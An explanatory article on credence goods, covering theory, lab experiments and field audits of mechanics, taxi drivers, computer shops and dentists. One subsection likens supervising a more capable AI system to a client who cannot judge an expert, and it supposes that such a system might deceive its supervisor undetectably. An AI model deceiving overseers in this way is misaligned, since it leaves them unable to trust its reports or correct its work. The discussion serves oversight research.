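# Overseeing experts whose work you cannot judge: evidence from economics and organizations, and what it means for supervising AI

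## What makes an expert's work impossible for the client to judge?

A credence good is a service whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, often even after delivery. The standard example is car repair, and others include medical treatment, legal advice, computer repair and a taxi ride through an unfamiliar city.

Suppose a car's cooler leaks. The fault may lie in a gasket, which is cheap to replace, or the whole cooler may be broken. The driver cannot tell which, but a mechanic can. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use this case to distinguish three ways the mechanic might fail the driver. Undertreatment means doing too little to solve the problem, such as changing only the gasket when the cooler is broken. The leak may then stop for a few days and start again. Overtreatment means doing more, or something costlier, than the problem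 requires, such as fitting a new cooler when only the gasket is faulty. Overcharging means billing for more than was done, such as fitting a gasket but charging for a cooler.

Undertreatment uses up parts and labour with almost no benefit to the driver. Overtreatment fixes the problem, but the extra work costs more than any benefit it adds. Overcharging at first only moves money from the driver to the mechanic, but it does wider harm later, when drivers who fear padded bills postpone repairs, pay for several diagnoses or stop going to garages.

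The driver, meanwhile, sees only the car and the bill, and several different histories can lie behind the same pair:

| Actual fault | Repair | Bill | What the driver sees | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasket | Gasket | Gasket | Car runs, small bill | Honest |
| Gasket | Cooler | Cooler | Car runs, large bill | Overtreatment |
| Gasket | Gasket | Cooler | Car runs, large bill | Overcharging |
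| Cooler | Cooler | Cooler | Car runs, large bill | Honest |
| Cooler | Gasket | Gasket | Leak returns, small bill | Undertreatment |
| Cooler | Gasket | Cooler | Leak returns, large bill | Undertreatment and overcharging |

A driver who gets back a working car and a large bill can never tell from the car whether the mechanic was honest, made unnecessary repairs, or charged for repairs he didn't make.

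### The client as principal

In economic terms, the driver is a principal, someone who delegates a task, and the mechanic is an agent, who carries it out and may have different interests. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) described what such relationships have in common. The principal first sets a rule that ties the agent's pay to what the principal will be able to observe. The agent then chooses an action that affects them both. Problems arise when the two know different things, and Arrow distinguished two ways this happens.

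In the first, which he called hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does. A patient, for example, cannot check whether a physician is as diligent as she could be. The principal cannot deduce the agent's action from the result either, because the result depends partly on chance. In the second, hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, so the principal may watch the whole action and still not know whether it was the right one.

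Hidden action creates moral hazard, the temptation to act against another's interest when one's actions cannot be observed. The term comes from insurance, where a fire policy makes owners less careful and gives a few of them a reason to commit arson. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a background paper for that year's economics prize, traces the problem to a conflict of interest and imperfect measurement, both of which must be present. If staff always acted in both parties' interest, their employer could pay them a fixed salary and would not need incentives. An insurer that could see every careless act could decline to cover the resulting losses.

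The mechanic in the leaking cooler example benefits from both of Arrow's gaps. He knows more than the driver about what is wrong with the car, and he works on it while the driver is away.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Most sellers know more about their products than their customers do, but most markets still function. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates his classes with clothes and wine. Clothes are search goods, which the buyer can inspect before paying. Wine is an experience good, which the buyer can judge only by drinking it. A merchant can fool a customer with bad wine once, but the customer will then buy elsewhere.

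Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a class of goods for which this correction fails. Schniter, Tracy and Zíka (2021), in *Uncertainty and Reputation Effects in Credence Goods Markets*, quote their definition: the value of a credence good "cannot be evaluated in normal use", and the buyer must pay for more information to assess it. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, identify two features of these markets. The customer lacks the expertise to assess which service is necessary, and it is cheaper for one supplier to both diagnose and repair than for two to split the work.

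Without the second ingredient, the driver could buy a diagnosis from a mechanic who does no repairs and so gains nothing from finding a serious fault. But Emons (1997) points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that once a transmission or a patient's belly is open for inspection, fixing the damage on the spot costs less than closing it up and having the work done elsewhere. The person who diagnoses the problem is therefore usually also paid to fix it.

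Dulleck and Kerschbamer's (2006) survey, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, centres on credence goods, which it defines as goods where an expert knows more about the quality a consumer needs than the consumer does. Wine is different, because a better wine is worth more to the drinker, who can taste the improvement. A repair is worth the same to the driver once it is sufficient, and anything beyond that only adds cost. If the garage replaces the entire engine when a small adjustment would have put the car back on the road, the driver "does not even perceive the difference". Repeated experience does not help much either, because a driver would get ten years of trouble-free motoring from a scrupulous garage and also from one that replaces parts needlessly.

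A second definition describes nearly the opposite problem, in which buyers know exactly what they want but cannot observe whether they got it. Dulleck and colleagues trace both definitions to the 1973 article. Buyers may want organic vegetables, tuna from boats that spare dolphins, or electricity from a low-emission plant, but they cannot tell the difference when they use the product. An honest inspector on the boat could tell tuna buyers everything they need to know. But if an inspector in a garage reported only which parts the mechanic had fitted, the driver still wouldn't know whether the car had needed them. Dulleck and colleagues use the definition based on need, and the experiments that grew out of their work generally do too.

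### What the client needs, what the expert did, and whether it worked

The two definitions differ on which fact the client is missing. It could be what the client needed, what the expert did, or whether it worked. In practice, a client can know one of these without knowing the others, and which ones are hidden varies by profession.

A patient who has had her appendix removed knows that the surgeon took it out and whether the pain has gone. She cannot tell whether the appendix was diseased because, as Emons observes, patients do just as well after an unnecessary removal. Dental patients also know what treatment they received, because they sit through the drilling, but the result can mislead them. A wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up may start to hurt, so a toothache does not prove that the dentist neglected anything.

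Drivers usually know within days whether a car repair fixed the problem, but if they leave the car at the garage for the day, they cannot tell whether anyone worked on it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their survey with the folk remedy, which is to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The old part is some evidence that the mechanic replaced it. If the driver can recognise a worn part, it also shows whether the replacement was necessary, so the request can reveal two of the three facts.

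A financial adviser's client can see from their statements which funds were bought and how they performed, but performance reveals little about the quality of the advice. Schniter and colleagues note that a sound recommendation can disappoint because of a market shock that nobody could foresee. A poor one can also do well in a rising market. Whether the advice meets the client's need often depends on whether the investment suits their circumstances, rather than on a scale from too little to too much. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer therefore use the term "mistreatment" for such markets, instead of "overtreatment" or "undertreatment".

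These differences matter because every remedy relies on someone being able to observe at least one of the three facts. Liability, a rule that the expert must solve the problem, requires a visible result. The client must also be able to prove a failure in court, which is harder than noticing it. Liability suits the garage reasonably well but fits the investment adviser badly, because making advisers answer for every loss would punish bad luck as well as bad advice. Verifiability, which means the client can see which treatment was given, requires a visible action. A client who seeks a second opinion pays another expert to try to discover the need.

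Making one fact visible may also only change how the expert cheats. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of a garage that wants to defraud a customer who pays only if the car runs. Undertreatment is pointless because the garage would not be paid. When a minor repair is enough, the most profitable fraud is to do it and charge for a major one. Doing the unnecessary major repair would cost the garage more and bring in no extra money. If the customer can also collect the old parts, overcharging stops working, and the garage turns to overtreatment whenever the major repair is more profitable. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that, under fairly strict conditions, prices can remove this remaining temptation.

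The worst case is a service where the client can observe none of the three facts. A routine safety inspection comes close. Suppose a mechanic reports that he checked the brake lines and found them sound. The driver cannot judge whether they were sound and did not see the check. He will also learn little if the brakes work next week, since they would most likely have worked without the check.

### Dishonest, careless or simply wrong

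The cheats described so far all knew the truth and chose to ignore it. But a driver who has paid for an unnecessary cooler cannot tell whether the mechanic lied, glanced at the engine and guessed, or examined it carefully and made a mistake. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside differences in skill and unseen effort in a footnote, because they consider these problems less specific to credence goods. That keeps their model tractable but leaves out much of what clients face.

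*The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) accounts for differences in experts' skill. In its model, some experts always diagnose correctly, others only sometimes do, and customers cannot tell them apart. This can lead to both overtreatment and undertreatment. A weak diagnostician may even serve clients best by ignoring his own diagnosis and giving everyone the same treatment.

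For example, suppose that of 100 leaking cars, half need a new gasket and half need a new cooler, and the mechanic diagnoses 80 percent of each group correctly. An unnecessary cooler wastes $300, and a missed one leads to a breakdown costing $2,000. If he follows his diagnoses, he misses 10 broken coolers and replaces 10 good ones, for a total loss of $23,000. If he replaces the cooler in every car, 50 are unnecessary, but the total loss is only $15,000. Replacing every cooler is therefore the best this mechanic can do, though an investigator who saw it would probably suspect fraud.

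Sincere error is common enough to matter in practice. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, compared the portfolios of a large sample of Canadian advisers with those of their clients. The advisers typically invested their own money as they told clients to. They traded often, chased past returns, favoured expensive actively managed funds and diversified too little, and their net returns of −3 percent a year were similar to their clients'. Linnainmaa and colleagues reject the explanation that advisers held these portfolios only to convince clients to do the same. But Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review undercover studies in which other advisers steered people towards products that paid high commissions. An individual client has no good way to tell whether an adviser is sincerely mistaken or seeking commissions.

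Clients who judge an expert's work anyway can get it wrong. In one version of an online experiment by Schniter and colleagues, some buyers purchased a service that worked only two times in three, even when it was the right choice. When the more expensive service failed through bad luck, buyers tended to give the expert a poor rating. In another version, the expert's diagnostic test was right only three times in four. Buyers who had bought more than they needed most often said they were satisfied, although the expert might have oversold them on purpose.

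The remedy for bad advice depends on its cause. Different pay or stiffer penalties may change the behaviour of an expert who knows the advice is bad, or one who has not bothered to check. They do little to change an adviser who believes in the bad funds he recommends and holds them in his own retirement account. He needs better training, or the client needs a way to recognise and avoid him.

### When the expert is an AI system

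A person who supervises an AI system more capable than they are may be in the driver's position. The system may understand better what the task requires, its work may be too long or too specialised to follow, and a flaw may surface months later or never. The supervisor would miss an honest mistake as easily as a deliberate deception. Researchers have begun to study language models in the expert's role. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) examines how honest the models are when dishonesty pays, and *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) has GPT-5.1 play both experts and consumers. Whether the comparison fits a given job depends on the capability gap, meaning how far the agent's skill at a task exceeds the principal's skill at judging it. For some work the gap stays small however able the system becomes. A computer can check a formal proof line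 by line, and anyone can run a sorting program and see whether the list comes out in order. The supervisor resembles the client only where checking the work is about as hard as doing it. Deciding whether a research plan is the best one available, or whether a security review of a large program missed anything, takes much the same knowledge as doing the work.

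## When do prices and rules make honesty pay?

A client who cannot judge a repair can usually still see the prices, and under some conditions she can tell from them whether the expert gains by cheating. Dulleck and Kerschbamer built their model on this idea and found that prices alone can keep experts honest if there is either liability, meaning the expert must solve the problem, or verifiability, meaning the client can see which treatment he gave.

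### A worked example

Suppose the leaking cooler's problem is equally likely to be small (the gasket) or big (the cooler itself). The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only the small problem. The expensive one costs him 6 and fixes either. The client gets a value of 10 if the problem is fixed and nothing if it isn't, but she pays either way. If she doesn't go to the expert, she gets 1.6.

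Each expert posts a price, in whole numbers, for each treatment. The client compares the prices and either picks an expert or stays away. The expert then learns, at no cost and without error, which problem the client has, and chooses which treatment to provide and what to charge. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* has AI models play this game and works out what purely self-interested players would do when four experts compete for four clients and an expert without clients earns nothing.

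With neither rule, the expert gives every client the cheap treatment, which leaves big problems unsolved, and charges the higher of his two prices. The client expects this, so she looks only at the higher price. She has an even chance of getting 10, so a visit is worth 5 minus the price. That beats 1.6 only if the price is 3 or less. A price of 2 would only cover the expert's costs, so every expert charges 3.

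Under verifiability, the expert must charge the price of the treatment he gives, so his temptation depends on his markups, meaning price minus cost. He fits a cooler in every car if coolers earn him more than gaskets, and only gaskets if those earn him more. Equal markups remove both temptations. Competition leads experts to charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, a markup of 1 on each. The client pays 5 on average and always has her problem solved, so she gains 5. An expert who charged 7 for the expensive treatment but earned less on the cheap one would sell everyone the expensive one, and his clients would gain only 3. One who charged 3 for the cheap treatment but earned less on the expensive one would undertreat, and his clients would gain only 2. Clients can work this out from the prices, so they avoid both experts.

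Under liability, the expert uses the cheap treatment whenever it is enough but always charges the higher price. The client again looks only at the higher price, which competition pushes down to 5. At this price the expert earns 3 on a small problem and loses 1 on a big one. He may overcharge clients with small problems, but they expected to pay 5 from the start.

| Rule | Price paid | Treatment | Average gain per client | Average profit per expert | Total for all eight |
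|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | Always cheap | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | 3 or 7 | As needed | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | 5 | As needed | 5 | 1 | 24 |

No arrangement could produce a total net gain of more than 24. The right treatment produces 10 and costs 4 on average, which leaves 6 for each of the four pairs.

In the model, competition affects who receives this surplus but not whether experts are honest. An expert with no rivals would charge 6 and 10 under verifiability, or a uniform 8 under liability. Either way, he would keep 4 of the 6 in surplus and give each client the right treatment.

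Dulleck and Kerschbamer see roughly equal markups in garages that charge the same hourly rate for every job, and a roughly uniform price in American health plans that treat each member for a fixed fee. When both rules hold, only overtreatment remains possible, and making the cheap treatment at least as profitable as the expensive one is enough to prevent it. Taxi fares come close to this because the meter records the route, passengers pay on arrival, and the fixed starting charge makes several short trips more attractive to the driver than one long detour.

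### What the result depends on

The model assumes that clients are alike, that they must accept whatever treatment the expert recommends, and that they know his costs. It also assumes that an expert who earns the same either way will do what the client needs.

Suppose some clients are more likely than others to have a big problem, and the only expert available can offer several price lists. He will sell an honest diagnosis at a high price to clients whose problem is probably small. He will offer the rest the expensive treatment at a bargain price with no real diagnosis, so some of them will get a new cooler when only a gasket is faulty. He can't offer this second group an honest diagnosis at a lower price, because the first group would then switch to it. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, this kind of overtreatment disappears once experts compete on price.

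If clients can leave after the diagnosis, the uniform price under liability may not last. At a price of 5, clients with small problems subsidise those with big ones, so a rival could do small repairs for 3 and send everyone else away. Clients would save money on average by trying this rival first, as long as a second diagnosis costs less than 2. The other experts would then see only big problems, lose money on them at a price of 5, and have to raise their price. Every client would still get the right treatment, but the half with big problems would pay for two diagnoses.

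The uniform price also works only if the expert must treat everyone he has diagnosed, because he receives 5 for a big repair that costs him 6. In a 2005 model by the economist Yuk-fai Fong, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer review, a lone expert may turn clients away, and clients don't value the repair enough to pay a uniform price that would cover his costs on big problems. The expert therefore has to post two prices, and only the risk of refusal keeps him from calling every problem big. For example, if he earns 2 by billing a small repair honestly and 8 by billing it as a big one, clients must refuse at least three out of four expensive recommendations to keep him honest. Some of the clients who refuse have a big problem, which then goes unrepaired.

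Fong, Liu and Wright (2014), in *On the role of verifiability and commitment in credence goods markets*, disputed Dulleck and Kerschbamer's argument that equal markups would survive even if clients could refuse treatment. Suppose there is only one garage, a repair is worth 10 to the client, and staying away is worth nothing. If clients had to accept the garage's recommendation, it could charge 8 for a small repair and 12 for a big one. Clients would gain 2 on a small repair and lose 2 on a big one, so on average they would break even. But a client who can refuse will not pay 12 for a repair worth 10. The garage must then keep its prices down, and it may earn more by recommending the same treatment to everyone. Fong and colleagues found that, whatever the costs and probabilities, the game has equilibria in which the expert cheats, and that in some cases liability does better than verifiability.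 They also found that a few honest experts can make matters worse, because clients become more willing to accept recommendations and the dishonest experts can raise their prices.

Clients who can refuse a recommendation may also want to check it first. Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, adds this option to the model and finds that clients gain only when checking is neither free nor too expensive. When it is too expensive, clients refuse worthwhile repairs. When it is free, the expert sets prices that capture the whole benefit of the repair.

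The assumption that clients know the expert's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call "very strong", matters most under verifiability. The client can take reassurance from prices of 3 and 7 only if she knows that a cooler costs the garage 6. If the garage finds a supplier who charges 5, its markup on coolers is 2 and it gains by fitting them unnecessarily. If its cost rises to 7, it gains by fitting only gaskets. The client sees the same price list in all three cases. Hilger (2016), in *Why Don't People Trust Experts?*, generalised the model to clients who do not know experts' costs and found that some mistreatment is then inevitable in a wide range of markets.

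Liability alone can also leave some big problems unsolved. Li, Ouyang and Zhang show this in *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability* for an expert whose cost of fixing a big problem may be high or low. Adding verifiability leads to some overtreatment, but clients and experts together do better because more big problems get fixed.

### What happened in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested the model on 936 students. They switched liability, verifiability, competition and reputation on or off separately, producing 16 versions of the market. The students played for 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four clients, and earned 14 euros on average. After each round, clients could tell from their earnings whether the seller had solved their problem and what he had charged, but not whether a cheaper treatment would have been enough.

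In the basic version, the computer paired each client with one seller at random. Sellers also received 1.6 if no trade took place. Without rules, the prediction is therefore that nobody trades, because a client would pay at most 3, which would leave the seller a profit of only 1. With either rule, the prediction is that everybody trades and every client gets the right treatment.

| Basic version | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability | Both rules |
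|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Big problems undertreated | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Overcharging, where possible | 88% | Impossible | 75% | Impossible |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |

Liability worked roughly as the model predicts, but verifiability made no significant difference. In both markets without liability, clients earned about 1 per round, less than they would have earned by staying out. They learned this slowly, and 32 percent traded again in the next round even after a seller had undertreated them, compared with 57 percent after a successful treatment.

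However, clients paid more under liability, an average of 7.77 compared with 7.08 when there were no rules. Sellers also overcharged in three-quarters of the cases where they could, but this cost clients little because most sellers set their two prices close together.

Verifiability should have led sellers to post equal markups, but they did so only about 4 percent of the time. They most often charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices look fair because an honest seller and his client each earn 4 from a small problem and 2 from a big one, but they tempt the seller to undertreat because he makes twice as much profit on the cheap treatment. Even the few sellers who posted equal markups often departed from the model's prediction, giving the expensive treatment to 40 percent of the clients who needed only the cheap one.

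In the versions with competition, each client saw all four sellers' prices and could choose among them. Prices fell by about 2 and more clients traded. With neither rule, trade rose from 45 to 73 percent, but undertreatment also rose, from 53 to 73 percent of big problems. That increase was not statistically significant, and across all the versions competition had no clear effect on undertreatment. The result is weak evidence that competition makes sellers cheat more, and gives no sign that it stops them. Even with more trade, the market achieved only 13 percent of the possible gains. Competition did more for clients under liability, where their average earnings rose from 2.12 to 4.56 per round. Sellers there earned less than they would have by not trading.

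Dulleck and colleagues tested reputation by letting clients recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but not see how those sellers had treated anyone else. With reputation alone, trade rose to 63 percent and overcharging fell from 88 to 62 percent. Undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56 percent, so clients trusted sellers more without getting better repairs. Combining verifiability, competition and reputation gave the best result without liability. Undertreatment fell to 36 percent and the market achieved 46 percent of the possible gains, a little over half of what liability alone achieved.

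### Sellers who care about more than money

The market without rules also did better than the model predicts. Nearly half the clients traded, and 27 percent of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. In *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck suggest that differences in how sellers feel about their clients' earnings could explain both this result and the failure of verifiability.

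Kerschbamer and colleagues tested this with 64 new sellers, under verifiability and with prices set by the computer. The most revealing prices were 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, because the seller earns 2 whichever he gives. A client with a small problem earns 6 from the cheap treatment and 2 from the expensive one. A client with a big problem loses 4 from the cheap treatment and earns 2 from the expensive one. A seller who wants his clients to do well will always give the right treatment. A seller who dislikes earning less than his client will give the expensive treatment for a small problem, which lowers the client's earnings from 6 to 2, the same as his own. A spiteful seller will always give the wrong treatment. The researchers then varied the price of the cheap treatment to see whether sellers would give up money to help or hurt their clients in these ways.

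The researchers could classify 53 of the sellers. Only 13, fewer than a quarter, behaved as the model assumes, putting their own earnings first and choosing what the client needed when their earnings were unaffected. Another 13 gave the right treatment even when cheating paid better, and 10 gave up money to make earnings more equal. The remaining 17 put their own earnings first but did not reliably help the client when doing so cost them nothing. Of the 30 sellers who put their own earnings first, equal markups can be relied on to work only with the first 13.

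Money still had a strong effect. At prices of 3 and 8, which make the expensive treatment more profitable, sellers overtreated 91 percent of clients with small problems. At 6 and 8, which make the cheap treatment more profitable, they undertreated about four-fifths of clients with big problems. At 4 and 8, where both treatments have the same markup, they still overtreated between a third and a half of clients with small problems.

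These were students playing for a few euros, and professionals may behave differently, though not necessarily more carefully. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a laboratory experiment in which professional car mechanics were more likely than other participants to supply unnecessary services.

### Why liability is sturdier, and what luck does to it

In a market without rules, the model already predicts the worst possible treatment, so kind sellers improve on it and spiteful ones cannot make it worse. Under equal markups, the model predicts the best possible treatment. Kind sellers cannot improve on that, but a seller who resents his client can harm her without losing any profit.

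Under liability, such a seller cannot undertreat. He can fit an unnecessary cooler, but neither a greedy seller nor an envious one has any reason to, because it costs him 4 and doesn't hurt the client, who pays the same price either way. Liability is also simpler for clients, who can see the most they will pay and don't need to work out the expert's markups. And it prevents them from paying for a repair and still having the problem, which is the outcome that does most to drive them away.

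But in the experiment, the software prevented sellers from undertreating. The results therefore show what a perfect liability rule would achieve, whereas a court enforcing a real rule has to infer undertreatment from a bad outcome. This works poorly when the outcome depends partly on luck. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that some illnesses have no adequate treatment and others respond only some of the time, so a patient who is still ill may have had excellent care. A court also can't easily tell whether a patient is faking pain to collect compensation, or whether a doctor is lying when he insists that a failed treatment worked.

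Car repairs raise a similar problem, because a poor repair may hold for months. A longer guarantee would cover more of these late failures, but it would also make the garage pay for breakdowns it did not cause and give the owner less reason to look after the car.

Strict liability can even cause overtreatment when the diagnosis is uncertain. Suppose a mechanic thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a new gasket will not be enough. The gasket costs 4 less than a new cooler, and the client's expected loss from fitting it is only 2, a fifth of the 10 that a working car is worth to her, so the gasket is the better choice. But if the mechanic faces a penalty of more than 20 whenever a repair fails, his expected penalty from fitting the gasket is more than the 4 it saves, so he will fit the cooler.

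Where liability is impractical, Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest paying more attention to whom one hires. Experts who want their clients to do well will give the right treatment even when markups are somewhat unequal, so knowing their exact costs matters less. Because such experts are hard to identify, Kerschbamer and colleagues propose looking for a record of volunteer work, reasoning that helping others comes more easily to people who care about them. They did not test whether volunteers treat clients better, and applicants who knew that employers valued volunteering would have a selfish reason to do it.

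## How often do experts overtreat and overcharge in real markets?

Ordinary records seldom show whether clients needed what experts sold them. *The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) reports that doctors perform caesareans more often when the operation pays better relative to a natural birth. This suggests that money influences their decisions, but hospital data can't identify which mothers didn't need the operation. In audit experiments, researchers get around this by sending undercover clients to experts with a problem whose right solution the researchers already know. Someone supervising an AI system could similarly slip in a task with a known answer.

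The researchers may know what the client needs because they broke the machine themselves, or because independent specialists have examined the client and found nothing that needs treatment. They then check what the expert did, for instance by taking the repaired computer apart, and compare it with the bill. If they also vary one detail of the client's story at random, they can see whether that detail changes what the expert does. The experts don't know that anyone is studying them, so they have no special reason to behave better than usual.

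Finding a suitable case can take a lot of work. For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) needed a patient with a tooth problem that dentists could see but should leave alone. They sent more than 6,000 emails, received 49 replies and chose one man in his twenties. Four dentists examined him independently. They agreed that he had slight decay in the enamel between two teeth and should keep brushing and have it checked again in a year. Gottschalk and colleagues ruled out a matching experiment on undertreatment because a patient would have had to go without necessary treatment during the study. Researchers can leave a car or a computer broken, so audits of repair shops can test for both overtreatment and undertreatment.

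### Passengers who seem lost

*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) describes an experiment in which five undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides on 16 routes through Athens. Three at a time, they took separate taxis from the same place to the same destination at almost the same time. One played a local and gave only the destination. Another also spoke Greek, but said he didn't know the city and asked whether the driver knew the way. The third said the same in English. Taxi fares follow the same rules all over Greece, so a driver would expect a Greek visitor to know the tariff but not the route, and a foreigner to know neither.

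Each passenger carried a GPS logger. The researchers counted any distance beyond the shortest ride in the group as a detour, and any charge above the correct fare for the distance driven as overcharging. According to Kerschbamer and Sutter, drivers took both kinds of visitor on significantly longer detours than locals, with no significant difference between the Greek and foreign visitors. But they overcharged 23 percent of foreigners and only 6 percent of Greek passengers. The drivers seem to have exploited whatever each passenger appeared not to know.

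Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that about 45 percent of the drivers took at least a short detour and 11 percent overcharged. The detours mattered less than their frequency suggests, because they cost passengers less than a euro on average. An inflated bill added about €3, or a quarter of the fare. The measure of detours is also rough, because two drivers may choose slightly different streets for innocent reasons, and if all three drivers in a group took a long route, the comparison would understate the extra distance.

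In Athens, the fixed starting charge was too small to discourage detours. In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013) report a starting charge of €1.19 and a daytime rate of €0.68 per kilometre, so a two-kilometre detour earned a driver more than the starting charge from a new passenger. The city also had about 350 taxis per 100,000 people, more than twice New York's rate for yellow cabs, and drivers often queued for a long time between rides.

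Foreigners may have fared worst because drivers expected them not to notice a false surcharge, or because drivers minded less about cheating a foreigner. Kerschbamer and Sutter acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations, because the passengers who knew least about fares were also the only foreigners. Apparent wealth, which the researchers varied through clothes and destinations, had no clear effect on fraud.

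### When someone else pays

A passenger whose employer pays for the taxi has little reason to question the fare. Balafoutas and colleagues tested whether drivers take advantage of this, an effect they call second-degree moral hazard. The passengers in the test followed a fixed script, so only the driver's behaviour could change.

Two men and two women set out for the same destination a minute or two apart. Each told the driver in Greek that they were not from Athens and asked for a receipt. One man and one woman added that they needed the receipt because their employer would reimburse them.

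Some summaries of this experiment give the effect as 13 percent and others as 17. Both figures are differences in percentage points, and they come from different versions of the study. The 2013 working paper covers 256 rides, and the 2017 article covers 400. LSE Business Review's *Taking uninformed consumers for a ride* (2017) gives the article's main results.

| Share of rides overcharged | Passenger pays | Employer pays |
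|---|---|---|
| 2013 version, all 256 rides | 22.7% | 35.2% |
| Men only | 14.1% | 37.5% |
| Women only | 31.3% | 32.8% |
| 2017 version, all 400 rides | 20% | 37% |

Mentioning an employer made overcharging about 55 percent more common in the smaller sample and 85 percent more common in the larger one. The average fare rose by only 6.7 percent, because most drivers still charged correctly and the others usually added only a few euros. Almost all of the increase in the smaller sample came from male passengers. Drivers already overcharged nearly a third of the women who seemed to be paying for themselves.

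Most of the overcharging consisted of false surcharges for trips to or from the airport, the port or a station. Some drivers tampered with the meter or used the night rate during the day, and a few rounded up the fare by more than 5 percent. But drivers did not take longer detours when the employer was paying. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest this is because detours use fuel, unlike false surcharges, and because a passenger who doesn't care about the price may still care about being late.

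They also consider whether drivers simply feel less guilty about cheating a company than a person. They doubt that this explains the result, since it wouldn't explain why drivers didn't take extra detours. That argument isn't decisive, because a detour also wastes the passenger's time. A driver willing to cheat the company but not the passenger would have inflated the bill and taken the direct route.

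The effect was much larger in Austrian computer repair shops. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a study they worked on in which researchers bought identical refurbished computers and tampered with one of the two memory modules in each. The computers would not start, but they displayed an error message that any specialist should have understood. Undercover clients took them to 61 shops, about a quarter of those in Austria. Some clients asked for a bill, while others said they needed one for their insurance.

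The average price was €70 without insurance and €129 with it, an increase of more than 80 percent. The university's IT department then checked what the shops had done to the computers. About a third of the increase came from unnecessary repairs, which shops made only when the client mentioned insurance. The rest, about €40, came from labour charges. Shops billed insured clients for about 30 minutes more on average, although replacing the module takes only 10 to 15 minutes. Three shops said the computer could not be repaired.

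Higher bills for insured clients need not be dishonest. A doctor might prescribe a more expensive drug to an insured patient because it is better and the patient can afford it. Kerschbamer and Sutter review an experiment by the economist Lu that tests this explanation in Chinese hospitals. Lu varied whether doctors believed the patient had insurance, and whether they expected to receive a share of what the patient spent on drugs. When doctors stood to gain, their prescriptions for insured patients cost 43 percent more than for uninsured patients. When they did not stand to gain, insurance made no difference. Doctors who were acting in their patients' interests should have responded to insurance in both cases.

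### Mechanics who cheat and mechanics who miss things

Car repair has a reputation for fraud. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer mention an old US Department of Transportation estimate that about half of all car repairs in the country were unnecessary. The economist Henry Schneider made 91 undercover visits to American garages with a car that had a loose battery cable, low coolant and a missing tail light. He asked the mechanics to inspect it thoroughly, recommend repairs and estimate the price.

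Kerschbamer and Sutter report that mechanics proposed completely unnecessary repairs in about 30 percent of visits and missed at least one of the three planted defects in about 80 percent. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer put the unnecessary work at more than half, perhaps because they count repairs rather than visits. The missed defects seem more likely to reflect carelessness or lack of skill than fraud, since a greedy mechanic would have reported all three, which he could honestly charge for fixing, and then invented more.

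Schneider also tested whether the prospect of future business made mechanics more honest. On some visits he said he was moving away and left packing boxes visible in the back of the car. On others he gave a home address near the garage and said he was looking for a regular mechanic. The mechanics diagnosed the car no better for the potential regular customer, and their recommendations and repair prices were no different. But they charged him less for the diagnosis, $37.70 compared with $59.75. That fee is about the only part of the service a motorist can easily compare between garages.

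Germany's motoring association, the ADAC, tests local garages by planting the same five faults in members' cars and sending them in for an inspection. The faults are usually a broken number-plate light, low pressure in the spare tyre, a loose exhaust, low coolant and a badly adjusted headlight, all of which appear on the carmakers' inspection checklists. Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, analysed the results for 134 garages tested between 2006 and 2010. The garages found an average of 4.24 of the five faults, and only six garages, or 4.5 percent, charged for repairs they had not made. Schneider's rate was similar, at three of the 51 visits for which Rasch and Waibel give a figure.

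These rates are minimums. The ADAC compared the number of repairs billed with the number carried out, so it would have missed a garage that overcharged for a repair it had done.

Rasch and Waibel then compared the six garages with the others. Three of the six owed more than they owned, compared with 12 percent of the others. Only one had more competitors within ten kilometres than the typical garage, compared with about half of the others. Three were close to a motorway, where more customers pass through, compared with 27 percent of the others. The six also found only three faults on average, while the honest garages found 4.3. With only six garages, one different case would change each of the group's shares by 17 percentage points, so the comparison can suggest causes but not establish them. It is also possible, given how few faults they found, that some of the six were disorganised and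 billed for the wrong work by mistake. Rasch and Waibel could not check this and assumed that the garages knew what they were charging for.

### Dentists with time to spare

In 2016, the Swiss patient visited 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. He showed each one the same X-ray, had a check-up and asked for a recommendation and a cost estimate. Fifty dentists, or 28 percent, recommended between one and six fillings, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs (about $550). Adults in Switzerland pay for nearly all their dental treatment themselves rather than through insurance.

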